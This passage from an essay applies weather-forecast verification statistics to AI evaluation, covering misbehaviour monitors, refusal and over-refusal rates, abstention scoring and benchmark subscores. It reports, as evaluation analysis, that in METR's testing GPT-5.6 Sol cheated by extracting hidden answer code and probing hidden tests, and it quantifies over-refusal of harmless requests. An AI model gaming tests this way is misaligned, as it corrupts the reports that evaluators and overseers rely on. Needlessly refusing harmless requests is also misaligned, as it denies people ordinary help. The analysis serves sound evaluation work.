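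Systems in daily use are closer to the meteorologists' situation because they constantly produce new cases, but the outcomes are harder to get. A rain gauge records dry days as reliably as wet ones, whereas somebody has to read an agent's session to find out whether it misbehaved. If reviewers read only the sessions that the monitor flags, they will never find the misbehaviour it missed, and they will misestimate the base rate. Also reviewing a random sample from each task type would give a usable reference, but reviewers would have to read more sessions as misbehaviour gets rarer.

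A long record is also less useful for testing a model that has already trained on it, and meteorologists now face this problem. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports on a workshop where more than 200 experts discussed how to verify AI weather models before forecasting centres rely on them. Many of these models use verification scores as training targets, which can make their forecasts too smooth or too rainy, depending on the score. A planned comparison of AI and conventional models will include regional assessments and checks for physically inconsistent forecasts, and its organisers want to avoid any overlap between training and test data.

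## Splitting results by outcome, and why some scores must come in pairs

Forecasters can sort their past cases by something they knew beforehand, such as the season or the region. They can also sort by the forecast itself, for example by grouping all the days on which they gave a 70% chance of a storm, or by the outcome, for example by grouping all the days on which a storm arrived. Sorting by outcome can make a good forecaster look worse than a bad one, even though it may seem the most natural choice because people care about storms.

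### Two ways to read the same record

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, treated a forecaster's record as a joint distribution, which gives the share of cases for every combination of forecast and outcome. Write p(f, o) for the share of cases with forecast f and outcome o, and p(o | f) for the share with outcome o among the cases with forecast f. The same record then splits in two ways:

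p(f, o) = p(o | f) × p(f)

p(f, o) = p(f | o) × p(o)

The calibration-refinement factorisation starts from the forecast. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) explains that p(o | f) shows what happened after each forecast (the calibration), and p(f) shows how often the forecaster issued it (the refinement). The likelihood-base rate factorisation starts from the outcome. Here, p(f | o) shows what the forecaster had said before each kind of outcome, and p(o) is the base rate.

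Sorting the previous section's invented year of rain forecasts by forecast shows that it rained on 82 of the 120 days with a rain forecast, or 68%. Sorting the same year by outcome shows that the forecaster predicted 82 of the 105 rainy days, or 78%. Multiplying 68% by the share of days with a rain forecast gives 22.5%, the share of the year's days with both a rain forecast and rain. Multiplying 78% by the share of rainy days gives the same figure. Each factorisation contains the whole record, so an evaluator loses information only by keeping one part and dropping the rest.

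If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. This standard works when results are sorted by forecast but not when they are sorted by outcome, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows with supermarket sales. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how many of each item the shop sells on an average day. Items with a forecast of five will sell five on average. But the items that sold nothing on a given day all had forecasts above zero, because sales can't be negative, so the evaluator will find that the forecaster was too optimistic about all of them. Among the day's best sellers, the same forecaster will usually seem too pessimistic. In both groups, the apparent bias comes from how the evaluator chose the items.

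Sorting by forecast causes a problem when an evaluator compares two systems, because each system's forecasts would define different groups. The days on which one system gave a 70% chance of rain might be harder than the days on which the other did. Glahn (2005) passes on Murphy's advice to split the cases by the same condition for every set of forecasts being compared. Sorting by forecast is therefore a good way to check whether one system's probabilities can be trusted, but comparisons between systems need strata fixed beforehand.

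### The forecaster's dilemma

The public often judges forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this and other cases to describe a bad incentive. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster does well by always predicting one.

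Their simulation shows how strong the effect can be. Each of 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a part that nobody could know, drawn at random from normal distributions centred on zero with variances of 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The ideal forecaster announces the knowable part, an uninformed forecaster always announces zero, and a third forecaster exaggerates by adding 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Lerch and colleagues scored all three on the full set of outcomes, and then on the largest 5%, those above 1.64.

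| Score (lower is better) | Ideal | Uninformed | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all cases | 0.64 | 0.80 | 2.51 |
| Mean absolute error, largest 5% | 1.35 | 2.04 | 1.16 |
| CRPS, all cases | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, largest 5% | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |

CRPS, defined in the next part of this section, is a score for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. On all cases, the exaggerated forecast has almost four times the ideal forecast's mean absolute error, but on the largest 5% of cases it has the smallest error of the three forecasts.

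This happens because very large outcomes are mostly cases in which the unpredictable part came out high. With these variances, the predictable part makes up a third of the outcome on average. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast therefore averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the exaggerated forecast averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. Keeping only the cases with large outcomes selects for days when the unpredictable part was high, and always adding 2.5 happens to make up for that. Forecasters can't use this advantage in advance because they don't know which days those will be.

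The incentive is even plainer when forecasters give probabilities for a yes-or-no event. Over all cases, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If the evaluator scores only the cases where the event happened, the score for announcing f is (1 − f)². That is lowest, and therefore best, at f = 1, so the forecaster does best by announcing certainty regardless of the evidence.

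The effect depends on how much of the outcome is luck. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation knowable, the ideal forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. Selecting by outcome will distort results less for an AI monitor that reads a complete record of file deletions than for a system that predicts which agents will misbehave next week, because the monitor faces little uncertainty about what happened.

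### Weighting thresholds instead of cases

Researchers can emphasise extremes without throwing away the ordinary cases. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to amounts, such as millimetres of rain. For every threshold z, it takes the event "the amount is at most z", computes the squared error of the forecast probability, and adds up the results:

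CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the amount is at most z, and y is the amount that actually fell. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z, and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted version adds a weight w(z) for each threshold:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

If w(z) is 1 above some high value and 0 below it, the score covers only questions about extreme amounts, but it still includes every day. A forecaster who gave a high probability of a flood gets a bad score on a dry day, because the forecast was wrong about the high thresholds. The evaluator chooses the weights before seeing the outcome, and each threshold contributes an ordinary squared error, so forecasters still do best by saying what they believe.

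In the simulation, this puts the ideal forecast back in first place, with the exaggerated one far behind. But the ideal forecast beats the uninformed one by only 0.001, because on most days both correctly give extreme outcomes a low probability. Two forecasts that differ only below the threshold also get the same weighted score, so evaluators still need an ordinary score for the rest of the range. Weighting doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell which forecast is better. In Lerch and colleagues' first experiments on this question, statistical tests with weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests with unweighted scores.

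### Which model forecasts record weather best?

Two papers from October 2026 show that the choice between these scores can determine whether AI or conventional models score better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based ECMWF model, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. They used the same forecasts and outcomes for all four models. HRES generally had the smallest squared error in cases where a record was broken. But on threshold-weighted squared error over all cases, it did considerably worse than every AI model for forecasts further ahead.

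The number of record-heat forecasts explains the reversal. The false-alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false, and the frequency bias is the ratio of alarms to real events.

| | Records missed | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

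HRES forecast record heat about 50% more often than it occurred, so it caught more of the records. An evaluator who looks only at record-breaking days sees that benefit but not the false alarms. The AI models forecast records too rarely, probably because their developers trained them to minimise average error, which favours forecasts near the middle of the likely range.

The weighted squared error also penalizes some mistakes more than others. Biegert and colleagues show that a false alarm adds three times as much to it as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on either side of the threshold. They warn that the score may therefore not suit people for whom a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm. When they separated how much information the forecasts contained from how well calibrated they were, they found that the four models' forecasts contained similar amounts of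 information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference between the models came from how readily each one forecast a record. A city that plans for heatwaves would learn more from the miss rate and the false-alarm ratio than from any of the rankings.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found similar disagreements among AI systems that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For heat two days ahead, the AI system WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS 20.8% better than ECMWF's physics-based system. In cases where a record fell, its ordinary CRPS was 3.1% worse. About 99% of the improvement in the weighted score came from cases where no record fell. Giving a low probability to records that don't happen is part of forecasting, but readers told that a system is better at record heat would probably not expect nearly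 all the improvement to come from cases without a record.

The gap widened for heat that broke the local record for the calendar month by more than two standard deviations, based on how much that month's maximum varies from year to year. For this heat, WeatherNext 2 was 60.9% better on the weighted score and 17.9% worse on the observed events. ECMWF's system had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 observations qualified, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

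Van Velthoven and colleagues also question Zhang and colleagues' inference, from an earlier comparison, that AI models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. In that comparison, the models underestimated records by more as the records became more extreme. An ideal forecast of the average would show the same pattern. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecast is 1.33 too low on average when the outcome is 2, and 2 too low when the outcome is 3. The growing error is therefore weak evidence of a limit on what AI models can learn.

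### Finley's tornadoes

A hit rate on its own is also a score on selected outcomes, since it uses only the cases in which the event happened. The false-alarm rate uses the cases in which it didn't. Together with the base rate, the two recover everything. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. The shares of all cases are then:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
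| Alarm | bH | (1 − b)F |
| No alarm | b(1 − H) | (1 − b)(1 − F) |

Brown notes that three numbers determine the table, because the four shares add up to 1. This is the likelihood-base rate factorisation for a yes-or-no forecast. Evaluators can therefore safely sort results by outcome as long as they report both columns. The JWGFVR guide suggests splitting results by properties that include the intensity of the observed weather, but Lerch and colleagues advise against splitting by observed intensity. Such a split is harmless as a description if evaluators report the results for mild and severe weather side by side and nobody ranks forecasters on the severe cases alone.

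Meteorologists learned to distrust single percentages from an early dispute. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), three critical papers appeared within six months. The problem the critics noticed is visible in the forecast counts, which CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, reproduces in its verification guide.

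| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. By this measure, someone who always said "no tornado" would have done better, being right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

The hit rate and false-alarm rate together give a fairer picture. Finley warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%, and gave false warnings in 72 of the 2,752 cases without a tornado, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. If he had never given a warning, both rates would have been zero. Never warning scores higher on accuracy, which counts misses and false alarms equally. Compared with never warning, Finley's forecasts avoided 28 misses and added 72 false alarms, so they were preferable for anyone who considered a miss more than 72/28,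 or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm.

### A monitor with few true alarms

The same arithmetic applies to an AI monitor that looks for rare misbehaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one session in a thousand, and the monitor catches 95% of those sessions but raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, the monitor catches 950 of the 1,000 cases of misbehaviour and misses 50. It also raises 9,990 false alarms in the 999,000 harmless sessions. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are true.

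The monitor reduces the sessions that people have to read from a million to about 11,000, and keeps 95% of the misbehaviour among them. A reader who saw only that 91% of the alarms are false might still think it useless, while one who saw only the 95% and the 1% might expect most alarms to be true. Accuracy doesn't help, because the monitor is right in 99.0% of sessions, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9%.

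The share of true alarms changes with the base rate even if the monitor stays the same. On a test set in which half the sessions involve misbehaviour, 99% of its alarms would be true, but that figure depends on the test set as much as on the monitor. Hit rates and false-alarm rates carry over better to other test sets because each uses only one column of the table, though they can still change if the kind of misbehaviour or harmless session changes. For half of the alarms to be true at the original base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

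### Refusals and abstentions

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is its hit rate, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses is its false-alarm rate, which AI researchers often call over-refusal. A safety benchmark made up only of harmful requests measures only the hit rate, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

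Suppose Model P refuses 99% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, while Model Q refuses 96% and 1%. P looks better if we count only the harmful requests. But if both models receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, P answers 10 harmful requests and Q answers 40, while P refuses 119,880 harmless requests and Q refuses 9,990. Choosing P therefore prevents 30 harmful answers but refuses about 110,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 3,700 for each harmful answer prevented. Few people would accept that tradeoff to prevent crude jokes, but it might be justified to prevent instructions that could help someone cause a mass killing.

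The harmless requests in the test need as much thought as the harmful ones. If they are all obviously innocent, such as a request for a soup recipe, almost any model will have a low false-alarm rate. Evaluators learn more from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer. But few ordinary requests resemble harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate on such a test will usually be higher than in everyday use. The two kinds of harmless request belong in separate strata, which the evaluator can define before any model answers.

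Questions of fact need a similar pair because a model can be right, be wrong, or abstain by saying that it doesn't know. The three shares add up to 1, so a reader needs two of them. Suppose that two more invented models receive the same 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
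| Model S | 450 | 90 | 460 | 45% | 83% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy on all questions puts R first, although R gave more than five times as many wrong answers. That score gives "I don't know" the same credit as a wrong answer, so a model never loses by guessing. Accuracy on answered questions has the opposite weakness, because it counts only the questions the model chose to answer. A model that answered one easy question correctly and skipped the other 999 would score 100%. An error count alone is no better, since a model that always abstained would have no errors. Reporting accuracy on all questions together with the share of wrong answers avoids these problems, and readers can subtract both from 100% to get the share of abstentions.

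Someone who wants a single number can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer. R has 50 more right answers than S and 410 more wrong ones, so R is ahead only if c is below 50/410, or about 0.12. The penalty also determines when a model should guess. If an answer has probability p of being right, it scores p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

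A wrong answer given with great confidence is more likely to mislead than one that comes with a warning, so evaluators can also count the errors a model made with, say, at least 90% stated confidence. To judge whether that confidence is justified, they should start from the forecast, as Murphy and Winkler's calibration-refinement factorisation does, and calculate what share of all answers given with that confidence were right. Judging the model's confidence from its wrong answers alone would repeat the forecaster's dilemma, since a well-calibrated model that is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers will get about 100 of them wrong.

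### What to do with runs in which a model cheats

Evaluators sometimes decide which runs to count based on their outcomes. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, faced this issue with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced the model in June 2026 as the company's new flagship. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 software tasks, which, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, take people between a few minutes and a day.

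METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

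| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding runs that contain cheating has the same flaw as dropping runs that time out, because METR can identify them only after the model has acted. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly, discarding those runs removes failures and makes the model look more capable than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the runs as failures can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can pass the test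 by any means, including cheating.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solves 20 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats in 60. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If a report gives the honest success rate and the cheating rate separately for each task length, readers can calculate all three figures. They can then choose the numbers they need to judge what the model could do with a stricter supervisor or whether it will follow instructions.

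METR considers none of its three estimates a robust measure of what Sol can do. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on Sol's results on other benchmarks, which OpenAI shared. METR's usual rule leads to a similar judgement. It gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, which Transformer notes is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate could change with different instructions.

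### Who decides the trade-off?

Critics can fairly object that paired scores leave readers to decide which system is better. If one filter has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and another has 98% and 3%, the pairs don't show which to choose. But a hospital has to buy one system, and anyone running a leaderboard has to rank them. A developer could also advertise only the better-looking score in its pair.

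A system with a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than its rival is better for everybody, however bad each kind of error is, and Brown notes that the two rates are enough to establish this for yes-or-no forecasts. When each system is better on one rate, choosing between them involves a trade-off, and whoever designed a single score has already made it, often without telling anyone. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Another common score, the Hanssen-Kuipers score, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Finley scores 52% on it, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* reports, while always saying "no tornado" scores zero. Because Finley's data has 51 tornadoes and 2,752 cases without one, a miss lowers this score as much as about 54 false alarms.

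That trade can be a bad one. If Finley had issued warnings more often, he might have caught 50 of the 51 tornadoes but given 800 false warnings. His Hanssen-Kuipers score would have risen sharply, to 69%, while his accuracy would have fallen from 96.6% to 71.4%. Both scores use the same table and differ only in how many false warnings one more caught tornado is worth. Here, each extra tornado caught would have come with 33 extra false warnings. People with good storm cellars might accept that more readily than people who have to evacuate a hospital each time.

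A reader who can say what the errors cost can turn the pair into a single number. If a miss costs C and a false alarm costs D, the average cost per case is

C × b(1 − H) + D × (1 − b)F

and the system with the lowest cost is the best one for that reader. For the monitor described earlier, each caught case of misbehaviour comes with about 10.5 false alarms, so using it beats having no monitor if a missed case is more than 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. (This ignores the cost of reviewing the true alarms.) The CAWCR guide gives fog at airports as a case where the costs can justify forecasting a rare event too often on purpose.

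Many readers can't put a number on the harm from a miss, especially when it would fall on other people, but they may know how many alarms they can handle. If an operator's staff can review about 2,000 alarms per million sessions, evaluators can set every monitor to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and compare the hit rates at that setting. This ranks the monitors by a single number and stops developers from raising their hit rates by allowing more false alarms. The operator has to choose the limit before seeing the results, or a developer could ask for whichever limit favours its own product.

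## Subskills: when a separate score adds information

If an operator knows how many alarms the staff can review, they can rank monitors by a single number. Someone choosing a language model for general office work has no such limit. One model may write good code but read charts badly, another may do the reverse, and every further subskill adds another score to compare. There is a reasonable argument for ignoring most of those scores and ranking the models by one aggregate score.

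### The case for one number

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Buyers and regulators have to choose, and nobody can choose from forty scores that disagree.
2. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so one number captures most of what the forty would show.
3. Each part of a benchmark has fewer items than the whole, so its score contains more chance variation.
4. A developer with forty scores can advertise the five that look best.

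NIST, the US standards agency, wants good evaluation practices to inform decisions about buying AI systems. But buyers have different purposes, and a single published score gives every buyer the same weighting. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with subject and skill labels on every item. Its developers ranked 15 models on a general set of English questions and then on questions suited to a legal chatbot. The top two models, both from the Qwen 3 family, swapped places, which could easily be chance. The model in third place on the general set dropped out of the top five. A law firm does need one ranking to choose a model, but it can get a better one by applying its own weights to separate scores.

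High correlations between benchmarks partly reflect the range of models being compared. Height and vocabulary are highly correlated among schoolchildren because older children have more of both, but height is useless for finding the child with the largest vocabulary in a class of ten-year-olds. Similarly, a total score can separate weak models from strong ones but reveal little about how the five strongest differ.

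Scores on small parts of a test vary by chance, and developers can reduce this variation by writing more items. The total score varies less by chance, but it may be a poor guide to a particular skill. Which error is larger depends on the test, and educational researchers have a method for finding out.

A single number doesn't prevent selective quotation, because somebody still chooses which benchmarks go into it. If a benchmark's developers required a short list of subscores, as weather services do, readers would notice when a company left one out.

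### Haberman's test

Examination boards have faced demands for more detailed results for decades. Candidates who fail a licensing examination want to know what to study, and the US No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required diagnostic reports on pupils. Many boards therefore report subscores, which are scores on parts of an examination. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) explains a method that Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the testing organisation ETS, proposed in 2008 for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting.

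The test needs two definitions. Reliability is the correlation between examinees' scores on two equivalent versions of a test. It equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between examinees, with the rest due to luck. A true subscore, written sₜ, is the average that an examinee would get over endless equivalent versions of one part. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures how well an estimate e predicts it:

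PRMSE = 1 − E(e − sₜ)² / Var(sₜ)

E is the average over examinees. Var(sₜ) is the variance of the true subscores, which is also the mean squared error from guessing the group average for every examinee. PRMSE is therefore a skill score with the group average as the reference.

An evaluator can estimate the true subscore from the observed subscore or from the total score. The best straight-line estimate from the subscore has a PRMSE equal to the subscore's reliability, rₛ. The best one from the total has a PRMSE of ρ²rₓ, where rₓ is the total's reliability and ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The subscore has added value if

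rₛ > ρ²rₓ

In other words, the part's own score has to predict ability in that part better than the total does.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, work through an example from an examination for doctors in training. One of its six subscores has a reliability of 0.59, while the total predicts the true subscore with a PRMSE of 0.68. The ratio is 0.59/0.68, or about 0.9. Because this is below 1, the total is a better guide than the subscore to how well a doctor has mastered that part of the syllabus.

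A test for future primary teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects, shows how close the decision can be:

| | Language arts | Mathematics | Social studies | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the subscore | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| PRMSE of the total score | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Added value? | No | Yes | No | No |

Sinharay and colleagues describe a hypothetical candidate who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a total close to the average. The total gives an estimate of 18.3 for the candidate's true mathematics score, while the mathematics subscore gives 13.1. Because the mathematics subscore passes the test, the lower estimate is more trustworthy, and the candidate should probably study more mathematics. A similarly low score in science would be weaker evidence.

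With fewer questions, subscores can be badly misleading. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions from the same test into three roughly equivalent forms, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 6,035 candidates scored in about the lowest quarter in science, and a teacher might have sent them all for extra lessons. On the other two forms, 34% and 49% of them scored above the lowest quarter. Science scores on the first form correlated 0.42 with science scores on the second, but 0.50 with the second form's total for both subjects, so the total was a better guide to performance in science than the science score alone, even though half its questions were on mathematics.

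### How often subscores pass

*When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) applied Haberman's method to 25 tests in actual use. Sixteen had no subscore with added value, although subscores were reported for several of them. The other nine had at least 24 items per subscore on average, and only some of their subscores had added value. In simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 items and a correlation with other subscores below about 0.85, after correction for the noise in both, to have added value. In Feinberg and Wainer's data for two medical and public health examinations, 4 of the 12 subscores have a ratio above 1.

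A subscore based on many items doesn't necessarily add information to the total score. In one school test, a 55-item vocabulary subscore had a reliability of 0.85, but the total predicted the true subscore with a PRMSE of 0.87. The vocabulary items made up most of the total, and the remaining 18 items measured something closely related.

Feinberg and Wainer give a shortcut for test designers:

value-added ratio ≈ 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂

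where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its noise-corrected correlation with the rest of the test. For the failed subscore above, this gives 1.15 + 0.51 × 0.59 − 0.67 × 0.82, or 0.9 again. The shortcut is too rough for close calls. In two of the 12 cases, the full method gives a ratio just above 1, while the equation gives one just below it.

Most of these examinations failed because their designers built them to measure one broad ability and divided them up afterwards. Sinharay and colleagues contrast them with a personality inventory that had 30 scales of only eight items each. Its scales had an average reliability of 0.75 because each covered a narrow trait. They advise designers to plan for subscores from the start and to merge parts that are too similar, such as the theory and applications of physics. Another option is to take a weighted average of the subscore and the total,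 a form of partial pooling that often predicts better than either alone.

Similarly, few AI benchmark developers checked that their categories were distinct or reliable before publishing scores for them. Haberman's test would be an easy check to add, but two of its features limit what it can establish about AI.

### A few related models

An examination board may have thousands of unrelated examinees, while an AI evaluator has perhaps 15 models, several from one company. BenchHub's 15 include six from the Qwen 3 family, which probably share much of their training data. Even with 15 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.95, so an evaluator could not tell whether the true correlation was above or below Sinharay's threshold. Haberman's method does not account for this uncertainty, a weakness that *Added Value of Subscores* (2026)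 also raises for educational tests.

The answer also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Suppose that a model's true accuracy in one subskill is the sum of a general ability, which the total measures perfectly, and an unrelated ability specific to that subskill. The subscore comes from 100 items, so its standard error is at most about 5 points. An evaluator applies the test to a wide range of models and then to a shortlist of similar ones:

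| | Wide range | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general ability | 20 points | 2 points |
| Standard deviation of specific ability | 4 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the subscore | 5 points | 5 points |
| Reliability of the subscore | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| PRMSE of the total score | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Added value? | No | Yes |

The subscore fails for the wide range because general ability explains nearly all the variation. It passes easily on the shortlist, although the items and the noise are the same. A historian of AI progress could therefore drop this subscore, but a buyer with a shortlist should keep it. The buyer would still want more items, because a reliability of 0.44 means that more than half the variation in the shortlist's subscores is noise.

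### Information is not importance

Haberman's test also does not account for how much harm a failure can cause. Suppose every model's accuracy on safety-critical questions is exactly 40 points below its total. The subscore then has no added value under the test, because the total predicts it perfectly. But a hospital that sees only a total of 90% will not guess that the model gets half the safety-critical questions wrong. The test assumes that the reader can convert the total into the subscore, which requires having already seen the subscores. An evaluator who drops a subscore for lack of added value should at least publish the conversion.

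PRMSE is also an average over all the models. If the total predicts a subscore well for 199 models but not for a 200th that has a dangerous weakness, the subscore may fail the test even though it would have exposed the weakness. Where a failure could kill someone, the evaluator should report the subscore even if it fails the test, and use the subscore's reliability to decide how many items to add.

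### How much one number explains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide some of the best evidence for a single number. The team, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted one capability number to each of 179 models, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. The method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch updates as new results arrive. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

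score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The 1,324 scores fill only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, so a plain average would often compare models on different tests. The formula allows for the difficulty of the benchmarks each model took.

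On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variance. The capability numbers also explained 85% of the variance in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median variance explained was 62%. Combining benchmarks evidently captures something general that a single benchmark measures less well.

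An 81% fit still allows large errors for individual models. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is 20 × √0.19, or almost 9 points. Some of that comes from sampling noise and differences in how people ran the tests, but the errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variance. One was general capability, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

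A single number also depends on how developers divide their questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if someone split a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, fitting both would double its weight. Suppose an index contains one coding benchmark and one vision benchmark, and the coding benchmark's owners publish its two halves separately. Coding would then count about twice as much as vision, without any new questions. Fitting the results for individual questions would avoid this, but those results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their collection overrepresents mathematics and reasoning. The weights in such an index therefore reflect what developers have chosen to test.

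### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Factor analysis identifies a few hidden variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the results of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the total variance. Each benchmark's loading, which in a one-factor analysis is its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76.

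That is close to one ability by the standards of educational testing. Sinharay and colleagues describe a basic skills test with six subscores in which the largest component accounted for 4.3/6, or 72%, of the variance. They concluded that the test measured essentially one thing and that six distinct subscores were probably unjustified. The two calculations differ slightly, but someone who accepts that conclusion should hesitate to treat ten benchmark scores as measures of ten abilities.

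*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* instead treats the 75% as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic cognitive tasks. Factor analysis can find a separate ability only if some of the benchmarks test it. Specific skills may also explain some of the remaining variance, since a benchmark with a loading of 0.76 shares only 58% of its variance with the common factor.

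Earlier analyses found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis of 29 models' results on HELM that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with a correlation of only 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, another set of benchmarks, researchers could not fit an acceptable model that divided the tasks into their proposed capabilities, and they found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The comprehension factor in the HELM analysis had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, as one would expect if larger models tend to be better at many things at once. That tendency would produce a strong common factor even if the underlying skills were separate, just as children's height and vocabulary are correlated because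 both increase with age.

### Models with similar totals

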